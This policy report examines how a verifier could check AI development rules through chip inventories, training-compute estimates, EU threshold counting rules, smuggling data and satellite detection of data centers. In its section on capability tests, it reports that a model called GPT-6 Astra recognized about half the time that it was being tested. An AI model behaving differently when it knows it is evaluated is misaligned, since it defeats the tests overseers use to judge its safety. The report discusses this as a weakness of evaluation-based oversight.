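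- Voluntary reporting rates medium. Developers already publish documents about the risks and testing of new models, and could add incident reports or detailed test results, but only if they want to.
- An itemized inventory of the hardware in each data center rates low. An international body would need the power to demand it, and no such body exists.

For our rule, a chip inventory would be the most useful of the three tools, though it is also the hardest to introduce. It bears directly on 2A and helps the verifier notice missing chips, whereas the public database would mainly supply leads. A verifier that began with the easiest tool might build an excellent archive without learning how many chips a developer has. The inventory's low rating applies less to a regulator that already has legal powers. The European Commission, for example, could ask a developer for an inventory today.

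### Are judgments about individual states objective?

Because states have different nuclear facilities, path analysis produces a different inspection plan for each state. The IAEA considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, a practice it calls the state-level concept. By 2014 it was using tailored plans for 53 states.

Two states with the same treaty obligations may therefore be inspected differently. The state inspected more can reasonably ask whether the agency is following technical criteria or acting on suspicion. Member states questioned the concept at meetings of the agency's governing board in September 2013, and the agency held six technical meetings with them in 2014 before publishing its reply.

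The IAEA replied that only six factors distinguish one state from another:

- the type of agreement and the agency's existing conclusion about the state
- the state's nuclear facilities and technical capabilities
- the capabilities of the authority that accounts for its nuclear material
- whether the agency can use certain inspection measures there
- how the state cooperates
- the agency's past experience there

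The agency maintains that these factors are factual and that it applies them consistently. It also says that path analysis covers what a state could do, not what the state intends. Evaluation teams follow structured procedures to reduce bias, the agency consults the state about its plan, and the concept gives inspectors no new rights.

This reply is convincing for physical facilities, since other experts can check whether a state has a research reactor. It's less convincing for cooperation and past experience, because someone still has to decide whether a three-week delay was obstruction or ordinary bureaucracy, and a fixed list of factors doesn't determine how harshly to judge it.

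An AI verifier would hear the same complaint if it inspected one developer, or one country's developers, more often than others. AMC Insights proposes that certain anomalies in compute use should automatically trigger an inspection. It argues that states tend not to request formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would remove the need for an accusation, but somebody would still have to decide how large an anomaly must be to trigger an inspection. If the threshold is too low, inspectors will spend most of their time on honest developers, as in the log review above.

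### The case for starting with compute

The current disagreement in AI is over whether to account for chips first or to begin with safeguards and capability tests. It has sharpened with proposals for "pacing", or deliberately delaying the arrival of AI systems at a given level of capability.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies should begin by regularly reporting how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reported division and check that it left out no compute. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks nearly every pacing proposal needs this verified reporting because a developer could evade almost any limit by using chips that nobody monitors.

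A rule might prohibit a company from using its newest model internally for several months. An auditor could confirm that the model wasn't running on known machines, but the company might be using it elsewhere. Similarly, a company could switch off a required safeguard on hidden chips. Lifland adds that even a rule about safeguards needs a consequence for companies that fall short. If that consequence is a pause in large training runs, the verifier must be able to tell whether the runs have stopped.

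Finding unmonitored compute deserves high priority because, in the IAEA's terms, it is an objective that covers nearly every path. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) has a similar sequence of goals: tracking where the chips are, verifying that tracked chips aren't doing large-scale training, and certifying model evaluations.

Lifland says his confidence is medium and makes an exception for extreme measures such as shutting off the chips altogether. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that allocation disclosures are necessary for limits on compute but only "highly desirable" for other restrictions and safeguards.

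Lifland gives good reasons to think that verifiers will eventually need an inventory and an allocation, but they can start other checks before finishing both. If a developer openly releases a model without the required test, the verifier can establish a violation without knowing how many chips the developer has. It needs the full accounting only to establish that the developer complied.

Compute accounting may also miss some research progress. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), researchers need compute to test many ideas, but nobody has publicly established how much compute limits frontier research, and earlier studies disagree. If good ideas matter much more than large experiments, a developer could make rapid progress while its compute allocation looked harmless. This would be less of a problem if AI systems did most of the research, because those systems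 would need chips.

### The case for starting with tests and safeguards

The argument for starting with tests is that limits on AI development have significant drawbacks, so nobody should impose them before there is evidence of serious danger. Fist and colleagues would wait to pace AI development until automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, and they aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. In the meantime, they want cheap preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger never appeared, such as developing verification technology faster.

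The Existential Risk Observatory's *new ai safety treaty paper out* describes a similar treaty. States would pause AI development when AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable, then verify the pause through the compute supply chain, using customs data, inspections and reports of chip sales. Until the institutes reached that finding, even a complete record of everyone's chips wouldn't trigger a pause, so capability tests could be more useful.

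The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger also prefers another mechanism to reallocating compute. He favors blocking the internal deployment of new models, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments, according to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). Lifland and romeo reply that limits on research compute are similarly good or slightly better, and they would ideally combine these limits with delays or freezes on using new models for research. Even if Hubinger's restriction is better, Lifland's point about unmonitored chips still applies to checking compliance with it.

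A larger problem is that the tests may not be good enough to serve as a trigger. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested. Good behavior in a test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would behave just as well. A bad result is still informative, because a model that helps with a weapon during a test has shown that it can.

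Rodriguez also reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. If that account is right, their finding didn't change the release decision. A rule that depends on tests therefore has to specify what happens when the result is inconclusive.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who doubts that risk assessment is mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. This is a reason to improve the tests, and also to start counting chips before a test gives a worrying result. An inventory may take months or years, and by then the result that prompted it could be out of date.

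For our rule, a sensible verifier would begin both kinds of work at once but expect results at different times. It can request the dated declaration and the test report immediately, because this requires few resources and could reveal a violation of 1B within days. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could help check all four claims and need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how effective they would be. Most of the inspection budget should go to checking inventory and allocation, since the verifier can't confirm compliance without them.

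### Inspection money and research money

Research money isn't always best spent on the weakest check. A verifier may be able to strengthen a weak check with more inspectors and better access to records, without any new invention. Another might not improve however much researchers spend on it.

Suppose that more inspectors and better sales records could raise the chance of finding a hidden cluster from 30% to 75% within two years. Undeclared jobs on known chips, which have a 70% chance of being detected, would then be the most likely to be missed. If verifying rules on data center computations takes the five years that Harack and colleagues estimate, this year's inspection money should go mainly to finding hidden chips, and research money should go to ways of checking what known chips are doing.

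## How much computing power did a training run use?

Claim 1A, that the developer used its compute as it declared, includes the FLOP total of each run. A verifier can make a model-based estimate of this total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or a hardware-based estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The two estimates need different records, so a developer who misreports a run has to make both sets of records fit the false total.

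### Estimating from the model

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Its training data comes in tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the standard approximation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains the 6 in the formula that estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. To process a token, the model does 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes another 4 operations per parameter. The formula omits attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute in the models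 the paper covered.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many groups of parameters on each token. For these models, the formula should count only these active parameters. EngGPT2, from the Italian company Engineering Group, has 16 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) report in *EngGPT2* that they trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Using all 16 billion would give 2.4 × 10^23, overstating the compute more than fivefold.

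FLOP totals for the same training run can differ by about a factor of two, because some people count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation and others count them as two. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) puts the original training of an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^23, and a different way of counting probably explains the gap. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page of a research organization that tracks AI models, counts two operations, as chip makers usually do when reporting speed. A verifier should check which way a developer counted before concluding that it reported only half its compute.

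### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware-based formula is:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

A chip's peak speed is the most operations per second it can do in theory. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips achieve, and it's always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. According to Epoch AI, large training runs typically achieve 30–50%.

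### Both estimates for one model

Apertus 70B is a good test case because its developers published the parameters, the tokens and the chip-hours. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS released it in September 2025. They trained its 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, so the model-based estimate is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers' own figure in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% higher. The computation for attention could account for a gap of that size.

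The team also reports about 6 million chip-hours for the main run. The chips belong to the same generation as the H100, for which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have done 2.14 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The estimate then depends on utilization:

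| Assumed utilization | Hardware-based estimate | Compared with 6.3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 5.7 × 10^24 | 10% lower |
| 30% | 6.4 × 10^24 | 2% higher |
| 40% | 8.5 × 10^24 | 36% higher |
| 50% | 1.07 × 10^25 | 70% higher |

The 27% comes from the project's next release. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that each chip processed 5,474 tokens per second in one stage of training. This must be the figure for the 8-billion-parameter model, since the 70-billion one would have needed more than twice the chip's peak speed to reach that rate. The larger model may have run more or less efficiently, but the 27% is still a better guide than an industry average. With it, the two estimates agree to within about 10%.

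The European Commission uses the 50% assumption in its own worked examples. Applying it to Apertus would put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the model-based estimate is well below that.

Utilization varies widely between models and between stages of training. Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured 21% during the main phase of training EngGPT2, 14% while they taught it to handle long documents, and 8% in the phase after that. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), utilization averaged 35.7% for dense models and 22.0% for models with 32 experts. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, notes that utilization can drop below 10%. An outsider who assumed 50% for EngGPT2's 250,000 chip-hours would arrive at 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about two and a half times the team's total of 5.7 × 10^22.

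Asking the developer for its utilization may not help, because developers usually calculate it by dividing a model-based total by what the chips could have done at full speed. Putting that percentage into the hardware formula gives back the model-based total, so the two estimates will agree even if the token count is false.

A verifier can learn more by calculating the utilization that the declared figures imply. For Apertus, utilization is about 30%, which is ordinary. If it were 5%, the verifier should ask whether the developer had left out some tokens or also used the chips for something else. If it were 90%, the developer would probably have left out some chip-hours.

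Using the wrong count of chip-hours can cause a sizable error. The Apertus team says its count of 6 million leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. It estimates that a realistic run, including such overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. Average utilization over those hours would be about 21%. A verifier who combined the 8.8 million chip-hours with the higher utilization of the productive hours alone would get 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 50% more than the team's figure.

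### Who controls the inputs

| Input | Where a verifier can find it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The released weights, or the developer's report on the model | Anyone can count them if the weights are public; otherwise the developer |
| Training tokens | The model report, training logs, lists of training data | The developer |
| Chip-hours | Cloud bills, or logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips | The cloud company, or the developer if it runs its own data center |
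| Peak speed | The chip maker's specifications | The chip maker, but the developer knows which chips and number format it used |
| Utilization | Training logs, measurements on the chips, comparable runs | Mostly the developer |
| Energy | Electricity meters | The data center operator or the power company |

A cloud bill is valuable evidence because it comes from someone other than the developer. Usage records for Apertus would lack that independence, because the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) runs the supercomputer and is also one of the model's developers. However, the project has released its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can check much of the token count themselves.

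Bills and logs also measure different things. For the small language models in *Reviser* (2026), the developers used training logs to estimate about 610 chip-hours, excluding about 33 hours of training that they had restarted or rolled back. For later experiments, their figure of about 970 chip-hours came from rental records, which include setup and idle time. A verifier who compared one developer's bill with another's logs could find a discrepancy even if neither developer had misreported anything.

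Energy data can support a chip-hour count only if it comes from a meter. The Apertus team's figure of 5 gigawatt-hours is what 4,096 chips would use in 90 days at an assumed 560 watts each, so it isn't independent evidence of the chip-hours.

Voluntary reports are often too coarse for this work. The criteria in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, include training compute to one significant figure, chip-hours, the number and type of chips, and the company that supplied them. A developer that reported 1 × 10^25 FLOP to that precision might have used anything from 9.5 × 10^24 to almost 1.5 × 10^25.

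### When the developer publishes nothing

A regulator can request the missing figures. Outsiders without that power often turn to Epoch AI's database, which covers more than 3,700 models according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's researchers enter a developer's own compute total if there is one. Otherwise they prefer the model-based method, because hardware-based estimates usually require a guess about utilization. If they have to use the hardware-based method, they fill gaps from public information and comparable runs.

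For models with almost no published details, Epoch AI can estimate compute from test scores. For each test, its researchers fit a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. They then use the curves to estimate compute from the undisclosed model's scores, and combine the results with what they know about the developer's resources. To make the comparison fairer, they may fit the curves only to models with similarly efficient algorithms.

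A verifier can't learn much from a model's scores about whether its developer is honest. If a model scores far better than its declared compute would predict, the developer may have understated the total, found a better algorithm, or trained the model on another model's outputs. The scores are a reason to ask for the records, but they don't show which explanation is right.

Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three labels, which stand for 90% confidence intervals:

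| Label | Uncertainty | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI puts GPT-4 in the speculative group because it had only secondhand reports from which to estimate the hardware and the length of the run. Figures that a developer reports directly count as confident. That makes sense for a research database, but a verifier can't treat a developer's figure as reliable while checking it. Epoch AI also records compute for fine-tuning separately, so its main total may be lower than the total EU law requires.

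### The legal thresholds and what they count

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is still 10^25 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (September 2026), a paper on governing inference, lists it as in force, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July 2026 changes didn't suspend the obligations for general-purpose models. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 frontier AI law also uses 10^26.

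The EU threshold will soon matter to many more developers. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission hadn't committed to one.

The Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which they treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, though they allow exceptions. A company that modifies somebody else's model usually becomes its provider if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For example, Apertus 1.5 70B began with further training of the first version on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 12% of the original total. Another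 company could have done that training without becoming the model's provider under this test.

The guidelines aren't binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before its release, with these applications:

| Activity | Counted toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
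| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training the separate models that a developer merges into the final one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
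| Safety tests and other evaluations that don't improve the model | No |
| Experiments that help only through what the researchers learn | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Every operation counts equally, whatever number format the chips use. The last row matters for hardware-based estimates because repeating calculations can increase the arithmetic the chips perform by up to a third. A verifier with accurate measurements from the chips has to subtract the repeated calculations.

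### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and discarded runs

The formula's 6 operations per parameter and token apply to training. Generating text takes only 2 of these, but in reinforcement learning a model may generate far more text than it learns from. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model produces a trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on the best tenth takes 4.2 × 10^22. A developer that counted only the training would leave out 77% of the compute used in this stage. The Commission's rule on discarded synthetic data suggests that it would want both counted.

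Helper models also complicate the count. *mSFT* (2026) calculates the compute used to train OLMo 2, a family of open models. In the reinforcement learning stage, it doubles the compute for generating text because a frozen copy of the model also processes each attempt. For the two smaller models, it also doubles the compute for training because the developers trained a helper model alongside the main one. The Commission's guidelines exclude the helper's training but don't mention the frozen copy, so two careful accountants could calculate different totals from the same logs.

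Merging models can also hide compute from anyone who looks only at the final version. In a late stage of training, OLMo 2's developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model three times, on 50 billion tokens each time, and merged the results. All 150 billion tokens count toward the training compute, although a description of any one run would include only 50 billion.

The smallest model in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* took 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and generating the larger model's outputs used in its training took another 1.4 × 10^22. Including that compute makes the small model's total eight times as large. But the developers used the same outputs for three models, and the guidelines don't specify whether to count all of that compute toward each model or divide it among them. Counting all of it toward each model is safer for a verifier, because a developer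 could otherwise lower each total by training more models on the same outputs.

Discarded runs can make up a large part of a reported compute total. *Piccolo* (2026) adds up 647 attempts to train a model, which took about 6,300 chip-hours, and converts those hours at the chips' peak speed into 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. This is a reasonable measure of the whole project, although its developers make clear that the chips did less arithmetic than that. It's far too high for one model's training, because the Commission would exclude attempts that only taught the researchers something.

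Excluding exploratory runs gives a developer a reason to call a run exploratory. A verifier can check whether the released model inherited any weights or training data from the run. If it did, the run counts, whatever the developer called it. A run that crashes and restarts from an earlier copy is harder to classify, because the computation lost in the crash contributed nothing to the final model and the guidelines don't mention it.

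### Estimates near a threshold

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. With that margin, if a developer reports between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be above or below 10^25.

In the earlier example, a developer declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from the cloud company's bills was 28% higher, at 1.15 × 10^25. The developer might have made an acceptable estimate of a run that was over the threshold. To find out, the verifier would need better records of the input that contributes most of the uncertainty, which will usually be utilization. Making more estimates with the same assumed utilization wouldn't help.

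An honest developer can also reach this range without intending to. The original run and further training of Apertus 1.5 70B add up to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the true total were 30% higher than this estimate, it would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. After training on another 270 billion tokens, an error of that size could put the total over the threshold. The real error is probably much smaller than 30%, because the parameter and token counts are public. For a closed model with the same estimated total, even Epoch AI's "confident" label would mean a range from 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25.

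Researchers face the same problem when they try to count models. When the guidelines came out, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been. For more than a third of these 327 models, the public evidence wasn't enough to tell whether they exceeded the threshold.

A verifier can check the documented assumptions for bias. Each may be defensible, but if the developer chose the lowest plausible values for utilization, chip-hours and generated text, the total is probably too low. Rules can also leave room for error. Under the rule that requires a test before a run passes 10^25 FLOP, a developer could pause for the test when its own estimate reaches 7.6 × 10^24 and still comply if the true total were 30% higher.

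## How many AI chips exist, and are any hidden?

To check claim 2B, that the developer controls no undeclared cluster that could carry out a prohibited run, the verifier can add up all the AI chips that factories have made and subtract the ones it can account for, or it can look for undeclared data centers. An estimate of a declared run's size doesn't help here, and the verifier can't request job logs or cloud bills for a data center it doesn't know about.

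### Counting chips at the source

Few companies can make an advanced AI chip or its most important parts. TSMC manufactures nearly all the processors, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

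A verifier with access to these companies' records could calculate the maximum number of chips produced. Suppose each chip of a certain model needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers delivered 8 million stacks for it. At most one million of these chips can have been made. The real number will be lower, because some chips fail testing and some memory is still in storage. If the designer reports 900,000 chips, the difference of 100,000 may be ordinary waste, and the verifier can compare the reported number with TSMC's packaging records. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar comparison in reverse, in which Epoch AI calculates how many components its estimated chip sales would have required, then checks the result against analysts' estimates of supply.

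Outsiders don't have the factories' records, so they estimate production from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, based on company revenue, chip prices, analysts and news reports. Most of its 90% confidence intervals run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. The estimates are best for Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipment numbers, and worst for Amazon's own chips. They cover only the largest designers and don't subtract chips that have gone out of service.

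The total also goes out of date within months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is a tenth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

TSMC's records wouldn't cover chips that Chinese factories make. This gap matters because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A worldwide count would need either China's cooperation or a much less certain estimate of its chip production.

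### From the factory to the data center

After a chip leaves the factory, several organizations may record it before anyone switches it on. A verifier can compare each record with the next.

| Record | Who would keep it | What a gap could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Chip factories, packaging plants, memory makers | Defective chips, spare parts, or chips that the designer didn't report |
| Sales | Chip designers, server makers, resellers | Unsold stock, servers still in assembly, or a sale through a front company |
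| Customs | The exporting and importing countries | Different product codes, goods in transit, or smuggling |
| Registry of chip locations | A regulator or treaty body | A late update, an unreported resale, or diversion |
| Site inventory | The data center operator | Chips in storage, under repair or scrapped, or chips at another site |

The registry is the least developed of these records, although seven of the eight treaty and verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. Without a registry, the verifier has to trace sold chips to a building through invoices, shipping papers and the operator's own list.

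Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is an unusually clear example of a gap between customs and site records. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's catalog of the company's sites covered equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the missing 50,000 chips at roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most of them were newer models. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, that many could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in under three days if they were all in one cluster. But they could also be in a warehouse or at sites that Nvidia didn't catalog. Nobody has proved they went to China, and Epoch AI's lower estimate for the number diverted is zero.

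A verifier looking into this gap would also want to know who controls the company. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

National trade records can disagree as well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, two customs agencies may classify or value the same machine differently. Investigators can use the discrepancy to decide which shipments to examine, but they would need the individual shipping records to go further.

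Sometimes a verifier can compare a buyer's orders with its space and power. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through another company. According to the indictment, that company couldn't store or use that many servers, and $510 million worth reached China. If the allegations are right, a visit to the company's data centers would have revealed the mismatch without anyone tracking chips across a border.

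### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Public allegations of chip diversion add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. To estimate how many more went undetected, Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power is detected, with a median of 25%. It makes a second estimate by multiplying the number of Chinese gray-market sellers by the volume each handles. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

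The first estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught at similar rates. The second estimate has a similar weakness because it relies on sellers journalists could find. The overlap between the two ranges is only partly reassuring because some of the same cases appear in both estimates.

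The central estimate is only about 3% of the world's computing power, but it is large enough to show that hundreds of thousands of chips can go missing from existing sales and customs records. It doesn't show that anyone has built a huge secret data center with them. One Chinese seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Many smuggled chips may be in small clusters whose owners make little effort to hide them, because selling these chips isn't illegal within China.

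### Known owners and known locations

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how much of the world's stock of frontier AI chips outsiders could account for. They found that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them "chips", because the total closely matches Epoch AI's sales estimate in that unit.

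Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total chips. For most of the traced chips, outsiders knew which company had bought them but not which building they were in.

That share has since risen. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. The 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79% because the total is uncertain. The two percentages also aren't fully comparable, because the newer one excludes chips not yet installed. In a November copy, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

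Epoch AI looks mainly for large data centers that opened in 2024 or later, and its database isn't meant to be complete. An older data center that now holds AI chips could therefore be missing even if its owner hasn't tried to hide it. Most of the data centers Epoch AI has found are in the United States.

### Why untraced chips may not be hidden

Most of the chips without a named owner probably belong to companies that outsiders haven't counted separately. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates mentions dozens of smaller cloud companies and the national computing projects that made up 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in a presentation to investors, but its chips could still be counted under "other".

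Chips also take time to reach a data center. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. Assuming a delay of one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. On that assumption, the other 4 million were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, and even a complete search of every working data center would have missed them.

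The ownership figures also contain errors. Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips each customer bought, so Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates with company spending. For instance, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from about 11% to 13% because the lower figure didn't fit the growth in Meta's investment. If the five largest American owners held five percentage points more of the world's stock than estimated, another million H100-equivalents would have a known owner. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents from the "other" category in April 2026. They had been counted there only because Epoch AI hadn't subtracted Oracle's chips properly.

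Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Housing it in one place would require a site about as large as Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment.

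This bound holds only if the known owners aren't hiding chips. A company could buy 100,000 chips openly and install 20,000 of them at an undeclared site, and outsiders would still count all 100,000 as traced. To rule this out, the verifier has to match each owner's purchases with its site inventories.

A company might have bought 60,000 chips and declared 51,000 at its data centers. If it also shows the verifier 4,000 in a warehouse and disposal records for 2,000, then 3,000 are still unexplained. Those are only 5% of the purchases, but they could perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months. The verifier should ask for serial numbers and resale records before it concludes that another site exists.

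Matching purchases also isn't enough, because a developer could rent a large cluster without owning any chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud companies. Claim 2B therefore requires customer records from cloud companies as well as sales records from chip makers.

National totals also depend on whether computing power is counted by owner, user or location. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI later estimated from customs and production data that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips, which probably explain part of the difference. Neither figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

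### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI gets most of its data center leads from news reports, company announcements and other databases, then uses satellite images to find the exact site. For example, after *The New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched those at an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana.

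In these images, the researchers look for three things that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- rows of backup generators beside the building
- an electrical substation nearby

Cooling equipment also indicates the site's size, because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove and, from that, how much power the computers can use. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

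Results are usually less precise than that. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Confusing one type of cooling with another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI's researchers mistook the air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

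Building permits help to catch such mistakes. In the United States, data centers usually need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application may contain the generators' capacity, the owner's name and blueprints. Plans can change after the application, but a recent image can confirm whether the equipment is there. Figures from six sources for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147.

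The number of H100-equivalents a site can run on a given amount of power depends on whose chips it uses. Colossus 2 has about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, or about 480 per megawatt. At these ratios, a 100-megawatt site could hold nearly 118,000 H100-equivalents or only 48,000.

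This conversion is one reason some researchers doubt how much satellite images can add. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number, type and power use of chips are hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that images can't show the chips inside a building, but defends the method for tracking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, found inconsistencies between company announcements and activity on the ground. Images are therefore useful for checking a declaration about a known site, even if they can't confirm an exact chip count.

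Some sites are also harder to recognize. Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own chips. In China and hot countries such as the UAE, substations may be indoors. A verifier who has studied only images of data centers in Texas might miss these sites.

### Where detection breaks down

The best available test of how small a data center satellites can detect used a classifier built by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier correctly identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

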